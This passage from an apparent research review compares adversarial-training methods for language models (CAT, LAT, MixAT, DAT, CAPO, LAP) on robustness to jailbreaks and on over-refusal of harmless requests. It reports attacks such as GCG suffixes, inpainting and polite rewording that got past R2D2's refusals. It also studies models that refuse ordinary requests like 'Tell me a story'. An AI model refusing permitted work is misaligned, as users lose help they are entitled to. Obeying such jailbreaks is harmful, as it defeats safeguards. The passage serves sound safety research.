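The untrained Llama-3-8B scored 98.0% in one paper and 66.0% in the other, and neither paper explains why. All of Hu and colleagues' XSTest scores are multiples of 1/250, so they probably used the same 250 requests and either prompted the models differently or scored the answers differently. The size of the gap also varies by model. Of the two trained models that appear in both papers, the released LAT model scored 63.6% in the MixAT tests and 44.4% in Hu and colleagues', but the version of MixAT trained with GCG prompts scored 47.6% and 45.6%.

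A stricter scoring rule could produce this pattern. The MixAT developers checked only for refusals. If Hu and colleagues also marked down evasive or partial answers, the untrained model would lose many points, while a model that refuses half the requests outright would score about the same under either rule. The size of the fall therefore can't be compared between the papers. After CAT, Llama-3-8B kept 49% of its original compliance by one measure and 70% by the other.

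### R2D2 and the chat template

A chat template is the fixed formatting that developers wrap around each message to a chat model. Researchers have usually tested safety with the template and knowledge without it. Xhonneux and colleagues object to this because a deployed system uses its template for harmless questions too. A model can refuse nearly everything in chat and still score well on a knowledge test without the template. Some multiple-choice tests also compare only the probabilities of the listed answers, so a refusal cannot show up in the score.

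R2D2, the model trained on GCG suffixes, is the clearest case. It refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb", but complied with both when they began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learnt to refuse commands. Its refusals were too sensitive to politeness and not sensitive enough to the topic.

R2D2's tendency to refuse harmless requests did not show in its MMLU score without the template. In the *MixAT* tests, it scored 56.1% under that condition, and Zephyr without adversarial training scored 56.2%. With the template, R2D2 fell to 47.8% and Zephyr only to 55.6%. Xhonneux and colleagues also counted refusals among 5,700 MMLU questions asked with the template. R2D2 refused 308, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and Zephyr without adversarial training refused none. On the Harmless test, R2D2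 answered 42.5% of the requests.

However, polite wording did not reliably get past R2D2's refusals. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded harmful requests politely, 12.5% succeeded against R2D2, compared with 52.5% against Zephyr without adversarial training and none against the CAT-trained version of Zephyr. These figures may be too low, since the researchers found several harmful answers that their automatic judge had labelled safe.

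The template does not explain why CAT models keep their knowledge but refuse many harmless requests. With the template, the released CAT version of Zephyr scored 55.2% on MMLU, almost as much as Zephyr did before CAT, but answered only 50.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

### The quality of answers

A model can also answer a request, but badly. In comparing CAT with ER-CAT, Fu and Wang measured this by win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. CAT lowered the win rate of all six models. It fell from 90.96% to 15.76% for Mistral-7B, from 85.99% to 45.71% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91.14% to 77.07% for Qwen2.5-7B.

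The fall for Mistral is far larger than other tests would suggest. Xhonneux and colleagues found that its MT-Bench score fell from 6.74 to 5.81 out of 10 after CAT with the same perturbation radius. The measure may explain part of the difference, because slightly worse answers can lose many head-to-head comparisons. The training also differed. Fu and Wang used a later version of Mistral, adjusted fewer parts of the network and set looser cutoffs on the losses.

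Refusals alone are unlikely to explain Mistral's win rate of 15.76%. If its remaining answers had been as good as before, it would have had to refuse about 83% of these ordinary instructions to fall that low. Fu and Wang do not separate refusals from poor answers.

Knowledge scores collapse if training is severe enough. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ and the setting $\beta$. When they varied the radius, MMLU scores ranged from 0 to about 39%, compared with 38.9% for the model without CAPO training. The models that were hardest to attack scored lowest. Their paper is inconsistent about the direction of the radius sweep.

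A score of 0 more likely means that the model had stopped giving usable answers than that it had lost knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%.

With a smaller $\beta$, CAPO trains the model to shift further towards refusal. As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.5, the MMLU score rose from about 25% to 38%, but the loss under GCG fell from 6.1 to 0.8, meaning the attack became easier.

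### Reducing the cost

Several groups argue that much of this loss of usefulness comes from the training method and is avoidable. One remedy is a KL penalty, which discourages changes in the model's output probabilities on harmless conversations. In the MixAT paper's tests on Zephyr, LAT with a KL penalty kept XSTest compliance at 93.2%, compared with 38.4% for LAT with the usual training loss on good answers. But 97.5% of harmful requests succeeded under at least one attack with the KL penalty, compared with 52.5% with the usual loss. In this case, the penalty preserved usefulness mainly by leaving the model vulnerable to attack.

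Hu and colleagues used a KL penalty for both CAT and DAT, and varied its strength and the number of attack steps. At each level of compliance, DAT resisted inpainting attacks better than CAT or MixAT did. When tuned to comply almost as often as the model without adversarial training, DAT was still about as robust to inpainting as the older methods, which inpainting usually defeats. DAT therefore improved the trade-off, but no model in these experiments combined high compliance with strong robustness.

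A KL penalty also preserves behaviour only on the kinds of prompt used to compute it, and ordinary conversations may contain few questions about killing processes. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations behind harmful answers, scored 0.672 on XSTest in Hu and colleagues' tests, slightly above the untrained Llama-3-8B. Their developers had included XSTest in the training data, so the score shows that a model can learn to answer particular borderline requests, but not that it will answer new ones.

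Preference losses are another remedy. Phi-3-Mini answered 90% of the Harmless requests after training with CAPO, compared with 65% after CAT, and it was also more robust with CAPO. However, the paper's appendix lists a radius for CAT six times as large as CAPO's on this model (0.3 against 0.05). The smaller radius could account for some or all of the improvement.

The best evidence that the cost is avoidable comes from changing which harmful prompts the training perturbs. The MixAT developers varied the share of rephrased prompts on Zephyr:

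| Prompts with perturbed embeddings | XSTest compliance (%) | At least one attack works (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests only | 45.6 | 75.0 |
| Half original, half rephrased | 74.0 | 15.0 |
| Rephrased only | 93.6 | 12.5 |

Perturbing only the rephrased prompts gave a robust model that was about as willing to answer as one trained on the same prompts without perturbations. This may be because the original requests, like many harmless questions, are short and direct, whereas the rephrased ones contain long persuasive arguments. Perturbing the short requests may teach the model to refuse anything short that sounds alarming.

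This explanation needs more testing because each row describes a single training run, and compliance at the mixtures in between varied erratically, from 41.2% to 86.4%. The model trained only on rephrased prompts also answered 7.5% of plain harmful requests, while the half-and-half model answered none.

More varied data need not increase refusals either. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of sampled prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the model became much more robust to inpainting while XSTest compliance stayed at around 0.4. Adding embedding perturbations did lower compliance in their experiments, from 0.536 after training on sampled prompts alone to 0.464 after DAT.

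Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. The MixAT developers stored the changes to the network separately from its original weights, so they could multiply the changes by a factor before adding them. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 led to many more refusals.

### Training for a wanted invariance

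Users want equally good answers however they word a question, and adversarial training can also target this invariance. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, gave 100 requests with ten paraphrases each to Llama-2-13B and rated the quality of the answers with a reward model. The best answer to a request could score twice as high as the worst. The paraphrase with the worst answer also tended to lie further from the original request in the model's activations, but this distance predicts the drop in quality only roughly, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

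Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), reverses the usual attack. LAT limits the size of a perturbation and searches for the largest loss. LAP limits the change in loss and searches for the largest perturbation:

$$\max_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad|J(\delta)-J(0)|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\delta)$ is the loss on a good answer when $\delta$ is added to the activations, and $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted change in loss. The model then trains to give the good answer under that perturbation. The constraint is meant to preserve meaning, on the assumption that a faithful paraphrase leaves the good answer about as likely as before.

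That assumption is questionable for the paraphrases that matter most. The constraint excludes any paraphrase that makes a good answer much less likely, even though the meaning is unchanged. LAP therefore trains on distant perturbations that the model already handles fairly well. However, in a test on Llama-3-8B, removing the constraint lowered the win rate against GPT-4 on the worst paraphrase from 4.98% to 1.56%.

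In the main comparison, LAP raised this worst-case win rate from ordinary fine-tuning's 1.44% to 1.99% on Llama-3-8B, and from 0.01% to 1.59% on Mistral-7B. The average win rate over all paraphrases rose by 0.1 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.4 points on Mistral-7B. These gains are small compared with the variation between experiments, since LAP scored 1.99% on Llama-3-8B in one table and 4.98% in another. A rival method that trains the model to give matching answers to real paraphrases reached a worst-case win rate of 3.09% on Llama-3-8B, but its average win rate was almost four points lower than LAP's.

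LAP barely changed the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, which rose from 59.9% to 60.4% on Llama-3-8B and fell from 58.7% to 58.4% on Mistral-7B. LAP also left most of the sensitivity to wording in place. With the best paraphrase of each request, the LAP version of Llama-3-8B had a win rate of 49.8%, about 25 times its rate with the worst paraphrase.
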